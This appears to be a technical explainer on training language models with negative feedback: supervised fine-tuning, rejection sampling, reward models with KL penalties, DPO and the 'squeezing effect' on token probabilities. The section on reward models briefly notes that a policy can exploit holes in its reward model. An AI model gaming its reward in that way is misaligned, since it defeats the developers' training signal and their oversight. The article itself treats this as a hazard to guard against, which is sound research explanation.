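# Fine-tuning language models on negative as well as positive feedback

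## Supervised fine-tuning and what negative feedback adds

Fine-tuning trains a language model further after it has learned from a large body of general text. The most common form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses only examples of good outputs. Developers collect prompts and responses worth imitating, and training makes the model more likely to produce those responses. Negative feedback is information about outputs the model should produce less often, such as a plan that breaks the rules of a game or the one of two answers that a reader liked less. Methods that use negative feedback include losses on pairs of responses, training on labeled failed attempts, and reinforcement learning, which raises or lowers the probability of the model's own attempts according to their scores.

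Developers usually use both methods. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes SFT as the usual first stage, followed by feedback on the model's own outputs. Reinforcement learning makes little progress from a poor starting point, where a great many different outputs are about equally likely.

### From token probabilities to a training loss

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of these:

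$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before position $t$. The model $\pi_\theta$ is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. Because the token probabilities are multiplied together, the probability of a response falls quickly with length. For example, a response of six tokens, each with probability 0.9, has probability 0.53.

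SFT takes a set $\mathcal{D}^+$ of prompts with good responses $y^+$ and minimises the negative logarithm of that product, averaged over the set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+)\sim\mathcal{D}^+} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t})$$

Supervised fine-tuning applies the pretraining loss to different text. In practice, only predictions of tokens in the assistant's response contribute to the loss. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, describes masking the loss on all other tokens.

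SFT does lower some probabilities, since the probabilities at each position must sum to one. A model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the gradient's push on each score as the target minus the current prediction, which is $1-p$ for the token in the example and $-p$ for every other token, where $p$ is the token's current probability. SFT therefore pushes down the score of every other token in proportion to how likely that token already was, regardless of its quality.

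### A problem with three blocks

Blocksworld, an old test domain for planning programs, illustrates the gap. A hand can lift a block only if the hand is empty and nothing rests on the block. It can then set the block down on the table or on another clear block. Suppose C sits on A, B stands alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

| Step | Valid plan | Invalid plan |
|---|---|---|
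| 1 | Unstack C from A | Unstack C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Put down C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Pick up A |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Stack A on B |
| 5 | Pick up A | Pick up B (illegal: A is on top of it) |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Stack B on C |

Both plans contain the same six actions. Suppose we train on the valid one, treating each action as a single token. At step 3, all the blocks are on the table and the hand is empty. The model gives probability 0.4 to picking up B, 0.3 to picking up A, 0.2 to picking up C, and 0.1 to stacking A on B, which is illegal with an empty hand. The SFT example changes the raw scores of these four actions by +0.6, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, respectively. The illegal action is pushed down the least because it had the lowest probability. Picking up C is pushed down twice as much, even though it would only waste a couple of moves.

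A demonstration therefore does not show which other outputs are wrong, and many of them are fine. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) includes a Blocksworld problem whose reference plan has four steps. GPT-4 produced a six-step plan that moved one block unnecessarily, and the automatic plan checker VAL accepted it. SFT on the reference plan would have lowered the probability of this correct answer along with the incorrect ones.

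A demonstration also doesn't show how wrong an output is. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) argued that likelihood training in general doesn't distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also pushes the model towards every demonstration in the set, including the poor ones.

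The invalid plan, labelled as a failure, supplies part of what is missing. It rules out one specific sequence, which is useful because that sequence looks so much like the right answer. A checker can add that the plan failed at step 5, though it does not flag the decision at step 3 that led to the failure. But a failed plan on its own does not show which plan is right, because there are countless other sequences and most of them fail too.

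Negative examples would be redundant if there were enough demonstrations to cover every situation in proportion to how experts act in it. An action that never appeared would then be one that experts avoid, and the model would learn to avoid it too. But real datasets often hold one response per prompt, so the absence of an alternative is weak evidence against it. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, and the fine-tuned model solved 122 of 600 new ones, though a model of that generation may have failed for reasons that no choice of examples would have fixed.

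### Training on the model's own attempts

Off-policy data are outputs from any source other than the model being trained, such as demonstrations written by people or outputs from an older version of the model. On-policy data are outputs sampled from the model as it currently stands. The difference matters most after a mistake. If the model stacks A on B at step 4, it faces a position that expert plans seldom pass through, and SFT has given it little practice there. Chaudhari and colleagues trace several weaknesses of SFT to this lack of exploration, since the model never tries an output outside the demonstrations and so never gets feedback on one.

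Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is the simplest way to include the model's own attempts in training. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues applied it to school mathematics problems in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023).

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on human-written solutions.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training question from the fine-tuned model.
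3. Delete every solution with a wrong final answer or a faulty calculation.
4. Among the rest, keep one solution for each distinct list of equations.
5. Add these to the human-written solutions and fine-tune the pretrained model afresh on the whole set.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, about 53 of the 100 solutions were correct, and about 5 of those were distinct. The roughly 47 incorrect solutions contributed nothing. The data are not strictly on-policy, because the samples come from one model and the training restarts from another. The same filter is conventional when a small model learns from a stronger model's reasoning, according to *Learning from Mistakes* (2026).

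The attempts that RFT deletes fail for different reasons. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) examined problems that a mathematics model solved only some of the time. On some, the model usually followed a reliable path and failed only when an intermediate step went wrong. On others, it repeatedly reached the same incorrect solution, which suggests a systematic misunderstanding. RFT discards both kinds of failure alike. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) expresses RFT as SFT with each attempt weighted by its reward and every negative weight set to zero. Setting these weights to zero keeps training stable but wastes samples, especially on hard problems, where most attempts are incorrect.

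Filtering for correctness also does nothing to preserve variety. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the 33-billion-parameter model got about 89 of 100 solutions right, but fewer than 3 were distinct. They attributed RFT's failure to improve that model to this lack of variety. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread across options. For options with probabilities $p_i$, it is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when one option has all the probability and greatest when all are equally likely. The four actions at step 3 above have an entropy of 1.28 (with natural logarithms). If the model had put 0.97 on one action and 0.01 on each of the others, the entropy would be 0.17.

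Low entropy is harmless if the favoured answer is right. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct, shows when low entropy is harmful. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose there are two problems. A model that solves each of them 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.30 and a pass@10 of 0.97. A model that always solves one and never the other scores 0.50 on both measures. The second model is better for a user who asks once, but it is a worse source of correct attempts to learn from because it produces none for the problem it never solves.

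### Where negative feedback comes from

Human comparisons are the most flexible source. A person reads two or more responses to a prompt and picks the best or ranks them, which works for tasks like summarising, where no program can distinguish good responses from bad ones. The verdict is relative, so the losing response may be perfectly acceptable, or both may be poor. It also applies to the whole text and doesn't include a reason. People also disagree. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely and still found that labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

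Since people cannot read every sample during training, developers usually fit a reward model, a second network that predicts human preferences and returns a score. It is an approximation, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that the policy can find the holes in it. The standard protection is a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy that developers usually take after SFT, together with a KL penalty, a term that grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from the reference model's. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted it from the reward $r$ of each response:

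$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the response, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model has $2.3\beta$ subtracted from its reward. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own samples is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty its name. They gave two reasons for the term. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

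Automatic checkers replace the judge with a program. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists unit tests for code, proof checkers for logic, symbolic comparison for mathematical answers and database lookups for facts. VAL checks plans. These checkers judge each response on its own and use few resources, but their verdicts are only as reliable as the checks, since a program can pass a weak set of tests and still be wrong. The scores can be very coarse. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe, gave 10 points for a verifiably correct response and 0 for any other, with a penalty of 10 for a response that ran to the length limit without ending. A score of 0 becomes negative feedback only when the training algorithm compares it with an average.

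Environment rewards come from tasks in which the model acts in a game, a simulated household or a piece of software. The environment returns a win, a loss or the share of the task completed, often only after the last of many actions. The score can reflect partial success, which distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt, but a single number then evaluates the whole sequence of actions.

### A short history

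Training against bad outputs dates back at least to the structured-prediction methods of the early 2000s, which raised the scores of true examples and lowered those of negative ones. In 2019 Welleck and colleagues used the idea to reduce dull and repetitive text. When their standard model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human writing. Their unlikelihood training added a term to the usual loss that lowers the probability of selected tokens, such as those that have already appeared in the passage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first developed on simulated robots and Atari games, spread to language models in the same period. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for later assistants.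 It the used SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on ranked outputs for 33,000, and then applied reinforcement learning against that reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the separate reward model and the sampling, and trained directly on pairs of responses with a loss measured against the reference model. In 2024 *Tulu 3* kept the reinforcement learning and the KL penalty but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the output, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

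### Three ways to use a bad output

Some pipelines never train on the bad output itself. *Motif 3* uses a preliminary model to find the failure-prone decisions in unsuccessful trajectories (full sequences of actions and observations from attempts at a multi-step task), then adds corrected actions for similar situations. These corrections are positive examples, so ordinary SFT can handle them. When the bad output stays in the training data, developers can use it in three ways, which differ in where they shift its probability.

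Negative examples can lower the probability of a bad response. The simplest method is SFT with the sign reversed, which minimises $\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$ for a bad response $y^-$. The part of an update that lowers the probability of a chosen output is called its negative gradient. For the invalid block plan, this method makes the six actions in that order less likely, but the loss does not direct the freed probability to the valid plan. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, point out this missing target and also that the loss has no lower bound, so training can keep reducing it forever. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, report that multiplying the SFT loss by a signed reward makes training collapse for that second reason. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of failures, but it weights them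 by how far they fell below a baseline and raises the probability of successes in the same update.

A training method can contrast a bad response with a good one. Each training example is then a pair of responses, such as two block plans, and the loss falls as the good plan becomes more likely relative to the bad one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works this way. It only requires knowing which response is better, which human comparisons provide without a separate rating of each. However, the loss depends only on the plans' relative probability, so it can fall even while both plans become less likely.

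Another option is to train on the invalid plan as text marked bad. Each plan goes into the dataset after a prefix stating whether it works or fails, and the ordinary SFT loss applies to both. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work that attached such prefixes to whole trajectories. Training raises the probability of the invalid plan after the failure prefix, and the success prefix is added to the user's prompt when the model is used. The loss has no term that lowers the invalid plan's probability after the success prefix, so the method depends on the model learning to associate each prefix with the right kind of plan.

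## What happens when training lowers an output's probability

The token probabilities at each position sum to one, so when training lowers one of them, the combined probability of the others rises by the same amount. The negative gradient determines which token is lowered, but which tokens gain depends on the softmax, the function that converts the model's raw scores into probabilities. Often most of the alternatives become less likely too.

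### The push on each score

Write $z_v$ for the raw score of token $v$ and $\pi_v$ for its probability in a given context. The softmax is

$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

so the log-probability of a particular token $u$ is $z_u - \log \sum_w e^{z_w}$. Differentiating with respect to any score $z_v$, the first term gives 1 if $v$ is $u$ and 0 otherwise, and the second gives $-\pi_v$:

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_u}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[v=u] - \pi_v$$

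SFT moves the scores along this gradient, which is where the pushes in the Blocksworld example came from. To make $u$ less likely, training takes a step of size $\eta$ in the opposite direction:

$$\Delta z_u = -\eta\,(1-\pi_u), \qquad \Delta z_v = \eta\,\pi_v \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

The unwanted token's score falls and every other score rises in proportion to that token's current probability. But a higher score doesn't guarantee a higher probability, because the softmax compares each score with all the others. The new probability is

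$$\pi'_v = \pi_v \, \frac{e^{\Delta z_v}}{\sum_w \pi_w e^{\Delta z_w}}$$

The denominator is the average of the factors $e^{\Delta z_w}$, weighted by the old probabilities. A token's probability rises only if its own factor is above that average.

### Two correct penalties with opposite results

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is", and each city name is one token. The model gives Sydney the highest probability, but the correct answer is Canberra. The table shows two alternative training steps of size 1, one that lowers Sydney's probability and one that lowers Perth's. Score changes are in brackets.

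| City | Before | After pushing down Sydney | After pushing down Perth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.454 (−0.40) | 0.708 (+0.60) |
| Canberra | 0.25 | 0.362 (+0.25) | 0.208 (+0.25) |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.125 (+0.10) | 0.072 (+0.10) |
| Perth | 0.05 | 0.059 (+0.05) | 0.013 (−0.95) |

Penalising Sydney and penalising Perth are both correct, since neither city is the capital. But penalising Sydney raises the probability of every alternative, including Canberra, while penalising Perth raises only Sydney's. Canberra's score rises by 0.25 in both cases, but when Sydney's score rises by 0.60, the average factor is 1.54, so a token gains probability only if its score rises by at least 0.43. Perth loses 0.037 in probability and Sydney gains 0.108, so about two thirds of Sydney's gain comes from Canberra and Melbourne, which were not penalised.

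For small steps there is a simple rule, which Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, derived for a single softmax. Compute

$$\tau = \sum_v \pi_v^2 - \pi_u$$

When training pushes $u$ down, alternatives with a probability above $\tau$ gain and those below it lose. The threshold $\tau$ is the sum of the squared probabilities, here 0.435, minus the probability of $u$. Pushing down Sydney, the most probable answer, gives $\tau = -0.165$, so every other answer gains. The threshold is 0.385 for Perth, 0.335 for Melbourne and 0.185 for Canberra, and in each case only Sydney is above it. In this example, Sydney is therefore the only answer to gain whenever training penalises one of the others, even one that isn't very rare.

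Entropy rises from 1.03 to 1.15 when training pushes down Sydney and falls to 0.81 when it pushes down Perth. In the benign case too, the remaining alternatives become less even. Canberra goes from 2.5 to 2.9 times as likely as Melbourne. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) proved more generally in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* that making a single negative step stronger never raises the entropy among the tokens it did not push down. If those tokens start out equally likely, they stay equally likely.

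### The squeezing effect

The Perth case is an example of the squeezing effect, named by Ren and Sutherland (2024) in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They proved that a negative step on a softmax classifier makes the penalised output less likely and the most likely of the other outputs more likely. The second result follows from the formula above, since the most likely alternative has the largest score increase and so the largest factor. The effect on the remaining outputs depends on the starting distribution. The freed probability spreads evenly if that distribution is uniform, but if one output already has most of the probability, nearly all the others become less likely. The squeeze is worse when the penalised output was already unlikely, and larger steps amplify all of these effects.

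The analysis was checked on a toy classifier with 50 classes. When every class had a probability of about 0.02, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the others. When classes 5 to 11 had most of the probability, pushing down class 11, the most likely, moved its probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the unlikely classes almost unchanged. Pushing down class 42, which had a probability of around 0.00001, made class 11 much more likely and every other class less likely, including 6, 9 and 10. Penalising a token the model almost never produces can have such a large effect because the score of each other token $v$ rises by $\eta\pi_v$, which doesn't shrink as the penalised token becomes rarer.

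Language models are vulnerable to this because they usually concentrate probability on a few plausible next tokens out of tens of thousands. Ren and Sutherland used DPO to train Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and random strings of words. In the main experiment, these responses became less likely over training, including the preferred ones, a fall known as likelihood displacement.

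To find the missing probability, the researchers took the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answers and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. The total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data). For comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers themselves from −130 to −90. The model was assigning more probability to its top-ranked token at each position, whether or not that token belonged to a good answer.

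A model could become more confident in its top choices for other reasons, so experiments that change the training are better evidence. Longer SFT before DPO leaves a more concentrated distribution, and the probabilities of the other responses then fell faster during DPO. Ren and Sutherland also tried SFT on both the rejected and the preferred answers, so that DPO would no longer penalise unlikely text. Before DPO, the resulting model lost to the ordinary one slightly more often than it won, but after four epochs of DPO it won 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 and 60% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku, and the squeeze was weaker.

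Adding rejected answers to SFT may not be a reliable remedy. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reproduced the squeeze on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Standard DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 11.9, making a whole answer roughly 150,000 times less likely, and that of rejected answers by 26.4. The log-probability of the model's top choices rose by 5.9. When rejected answers were added to SFT, preferred answers still fell by about as much (12.2), though unrelated responses fell by 20.3 instead of 27.6. Weakening the negative push only when the rejected answer was already unlikely worked better, raising the log-probability of preferred answers by 1.2 to 1.3. This supports the view that the harm comes largely from penalising text the model already rarely produces.

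The softmax analysis covers only DPO's downward push on the rejected response. The upward push on the preferred response can cancel the squeeze where the two responses share the same preceding text. Suppose Canberra is the preferred answer and Perth the rejected one. The upward push on Canberra changes the scores by $\mathbf{1}[v=\text{Canberra}] - \pi_v$, and the downward push on Perth changes them by $\pi_v - \mathbf{1}[v=\text{Perth}]$. The $\pi_v$ terms cancel, which leaves +1 for Canberra, −1 for Perth and 0 for the other two. Canberra rises to 0.486 and Sydney falls to 0.429. In the two block plans from earlier, the pushes on the first two actions cancel completely because both plans start with the same two actions. After the responses diverge, their tokens have different contexts, so the cancellation is no longer exact. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate when those contexts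 are dissimilar.

### No lower bound and no target

SFT has a natural stopping point, because the loss and the size of the gradient on the demonstrated token's score, $1-p$, both approach zero as the token's probability $p$ approaches one. Reversing the sign of the loss to penalise a token removes this stopping point. The loss becomes $\log p$, which goes to minus infinity as $p$ goes to zero. The gradient on the token's score still has size $1-p$, so it grows as the token becomes less likely.

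Three training steps against Perth, each of size 1, lower its probability from 0.05 to 0.0005. They also raise Sydney's to 0.90 and lower Canberra's to 0.08. Perth was already a rare answer after the first step, so the later steps mostly make Sydney, which is also wrong, more likely.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) shows where this can lead in unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular texts. With the reversed SFT loss alone, the model briefly got better at forgetting, then its general usefulness dropped to zero and it produced gibberish. The explanation given is that each step can move the output by a constant amount, so the model can drift away from its starting point linearly with the number of steps. The proposed replacement multiplies the push by a weight that compares the response's current probability with its probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the reference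 model:

$$\frac{2\,\pi^{\beta}}{\pi^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

The weight starts at 1 and, with $\beta = 1$, falls to about 0.02 once the response is a hundred times less likely than it was at the start. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) points out that this gives the loss a lower bound for any finite $\beta$. The model still drifts, but more slowly.

A lower bound doesn't supply a target, however. The reversed loss on "Sydney" is the same whether the right answer is Canberra, Melbourne or a city the model has never associated with Australia. The model's existing distribution, its prior, determines where the freed probability goes. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) considers a case with several tokens that are about equally likely and a long tail of rare ones. Lowering the probability of one common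 token moves almost all of the freed probability to the other common ones, so a right answer in the tail gets almost none.

Lowering an output's probability can improve a model if its prior is good. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained mathematics models only by penalising incorrect solutions, and accuracy improved. They attribute this to probability moving to alternatives that the model already rated as fairly likely. The penalty also has little effect on tokens whose probability is close to 1. If a failed solution contains an ordinary grammatical word with a probability of 0.99, a step of size 1 lowers its score by only 0.01. This protection is limited, as accuracy declined when training continued for hundreds of updates.

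Zhang and colleagues describe a failure that occurs because lowering one token's probability doesn't specify which token should become more likely. They use on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes responses and a larger teacher model evaluates every token. Training lowers a token's probability if the teacher assigns it a lower probability than the small model does. In one pairing, the two models used different special tokens to mark the end of a response. Training suppressed the small model's end token, but the small model gave the teacher's end token almost no probability to begin with, so that token hardly gained any. The small model lost the ability to stop, and its responses became longer and repetitive, even though its token-by-token predictions still overlapped closely with the teacher's. Giving both models the same end token fixed the problem, as did leaving end tokens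 out of the update.

These one-step accounts may not fully extend to a whole training run, where the distribution changes after every update and positive examples also affect it. Wang and colleagues tested this by measuring whether the negative part of earlier updates had made the final model's responses more likely. With negative examples alone, it had done so throughout training, so the redistribution acted like a steady target. In DPO, this happened only for prompts from a different dataset, and only late in training. In reinforcement learning, the negative updates mostly offset the positive ones and had no stable target of their own.

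### Penalising the probability or its logarithm

So far the loss has been on the log-probability. Zhu and colleagues analyse a loss on the probability itself. Its gradient has one extra factor:

$$\frac{\partial \pi_u}{\partial z_v} = \pi_u\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v=u] - \pi_v\big)$$

The extra factor $\pi_u$ makes the push on an unlikely token much smaller. A step of size 1 against Perth now lowers its score by 0.0475 instead of 0.95, and Sydney's probability rises only from 0.600 to 0.606. The same step against Sydney still lowers its probability to 0.513 and raises Canberra's to 0.316. For small steps, each probability moves in the same direction as before because the extra factor scales all the score changes equally, so penalising Perth still favours Sydney, though only very slightly.

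Zhu and colleagues think this formula preserves diversity, because plausible alternatives share the freed probability. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same proportional score increases but describes them as a "Rich-get-Richer" dynamic that deprives less likely valid answers of probability. Either effect can occur, depending on which answer training penalises. In the capital-city example, probability spreads out if training penalises the most likely answer and becomes more concentrated if it penalises any other.

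The loss that Zhu and colleagues trained with also differs from the one they analysed. It uses the ratio $\pi_u / \pi_u^{\text{old}}$, where the denominator is the token's probability when the model wrote the response. At the first update the two are equal, so the extra factor cancels and an unlikely token gets the same push as under the log-probability loss. Sampling protects unlikely tokens instead, because an on-policy model seldom writes "Perth" and so training seldom penalises it. On average, this restores the missing factor of $\pi_u$. A clipping rule also removes the push once a token's probability has fallen 20% below its old value.

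A fixed dataset of bad answers has no such protection. Suppose one update penalises all three wrong cities, with weights that add up to 0.75. If the weights match how often the model gives each answer (0.60, 0.10 and 0.05), Sydney falls to 0.535 and Canberra rises to 0.313. If the weights are 0.25 each, Sydney rises to 0.632 despite the penalty, and Canberra reaches only 0.260. This helps explain why the same kind of penalty can be fairly safe on a model's own recent mistakes and harmful on mistakes taken from elsewhere. Ren and Sutherland give a similar reason for the advantage of on-policy DPO, though they suspect it isn't the only one.

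### Effects on outputs outside the data

The calculations above treat each score as if training could change it separately. In a real model, the same parameters produce the scores in every context, so an update for one output also changes others. Let $h_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $i$ with respect to the model's parameters, and let $A_j$ be the signed weight that training gives token $j$, negative for a penalty. For a small step, Zhang and colleagues write the change as

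$$\Delta \log \pi_i \approx \eta A_i \lVert h_i \rVert^2 + \eta \sum_{j \neq i} A_j \,\langle h_i, h_j \rangle$$

The first term is the effect of the token's own gradient, and the sum is the effect of every other token in the batch. If two tokens depend on the parameters in similar ways, their gradients point in similar directions and $\langle h_i, h_j\rangle$ is positive, so a penalty on one also lowers the probability of the other. If the gradients are unrelated, the product is near zero and the penalty has little effect on the other token.

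In Ren and Sutherland's first example, training a small network on a picture of a handwritten 4 also makes it more likely to label a 9 as a 4, since the two look alike. In language models, SFT on preferred answers initially raised the probability of the rejected answers and of rephrasings that were not in the training data. Those probabilities fell later, as the direct effect of training on the preferred answers became dominant. The probability of random strings of words, which have little in common with real answers, fell from the start. SFT also made the model more likely to answer one training question with the answer to another, which Ren and Sutherland suggest could explain some hallucinations.

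Penalties also spread to similar outputs. During DPO, rephrasings of rejected answers lost probability faster than rephrasings of preferred ones, though training had used neither. This spread allows a model to learn something general from a finite set of failures. For example, a penalty for picking up block A too early in one problem is useful only if it also discourages the same mistake with other blocks. But the penalty spreads to outputs that the network represents as similar, and these may not share the mistake, so a good plan that resembles the bad one can lose probability too.

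The side effects of an update can outweigh its direct effect on a token's probability. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each token's probability moved in the direction its own weight specified. It nearly always did when an update included a single token, but only about half the time in full training batches. The end token was especially disruptive in one batch they examined, accounting for 32% of the influence that 200 selected tokens had on one another. These figures come from distillation, in which neighbouring tokens can have weights of opposite sign. A method that penalises every token of a failed attempt equally may have less of this interference within each attempt, but successes and failures in the same batch can still interfere with each other.

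## Loss functions for preferred and dispreferred outputs

Reversing the sign of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss lowers the probability of bad outputs, but the downward push never weakens and has no target, so developers seldom use this loss alone. Preference losses usually weaken or stop the push once a bad output is unlikely enough, and they differ in what counts as enough. Most require a good and a bad response to the same prompt, but some require only a label on each response.

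### From comparisons to the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from a model of how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. The chance that a reader prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

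Two equally good responses each win half the time. A response wins 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if its reward is higher by 3.

RLHF fits a reward model to such comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to maximise the reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

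This objective has an exact solution. With a little algebra, it becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is greatest when the policy equals

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is 7.4 times what it was under the reference model.

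Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it disappears when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains depends only on each response's log ratio, the change in its log-probability from the reference model:

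$$\Delta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the readers' choices, computed from these log ratios:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y^+) - \Delta(y^-)]\big)$$

DPO did at least as well as RLHF on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Ideally, the reference model generated the responses in the preference pairs. If the pairs come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference, which narrows the mismatch between the reference model and the source of the responses.

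### Two pushes with one weight

Let $m$ be the whole quantity inside $\sigma$, the margin. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g^+ - g^-)$$

Here $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, preferred and dispreferred. A gradient descent step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred response down, with both pushes weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start of training, approaches 1 for pairs that the model ranks incorrectly by a wide margin, and approaches 0 for pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin. Without this factor, DPO would reduce to SFT on the preferred response plus reversed SFT on the dispreferred one. Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted version and found that it could make the model degenerate.

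Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model is a copy of the model before training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of preferred response | −20 | −21 |
| Log-probability of dispreferred response | −22 | −30 |
| Margin $m$ | 0 | 0.1 × (−1 + 8) = 0.7 |
| Loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ | 0.693 | 0.403 |
| Shared factor $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The loss has fallen by about 42%, even though the preferred response has only 37% of its original probability. This is because the dispreferred response has become almost 3,000 times less likely, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. Training could have reached the same loss by raising the preferred response's log-probability to −13 and leaving the other at −22. It could also have lowered them to −40 and −49, which would have moved nearly all of the two responses' original probability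 to other text.

Weighting the preferred and dispreferred responses equally in the loss does not change their probabilities equally, because the gradient with respect to a token's own logit is larger for unlikely tokens. If the dispreferred response contains more unlikely tokens, its probability can fall much faster than the preferred response's probability rises.

The weight also shrinks slowly. At $\beta = 0.1$, the difference between the two log-probability changes, which is 7 in the table, must reach 29 before the shared factor drops to a tenth of its starting value. If both responses lose probability at the same rate, the factor does not shrink.

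The effects of the two pushes can also reverse during training. On prompts from outside the training dataset, Wang and colleagues found that the upward push at first moved the model towards the responses it eventually gave, and later worked against them. The downward push did the opposite. The formula alone is not enough to predict this reversal, because it gives the two pushes equal weight throughout.

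### What IPO, SLiC and SimPO change

The DPO loss favors a larger gap between the log-probability changes of the preferred and dispreferred outputs when more readers agree. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a gap of 4.1 if 60% of readers prefer $y^+$, and at 22 if 90% do. Most datasets contain each pair only once, so the recorded preference is 100% and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey, explains that this weakens the restraint $\beta$ is meant to provide, and the model can overfit the dataset.

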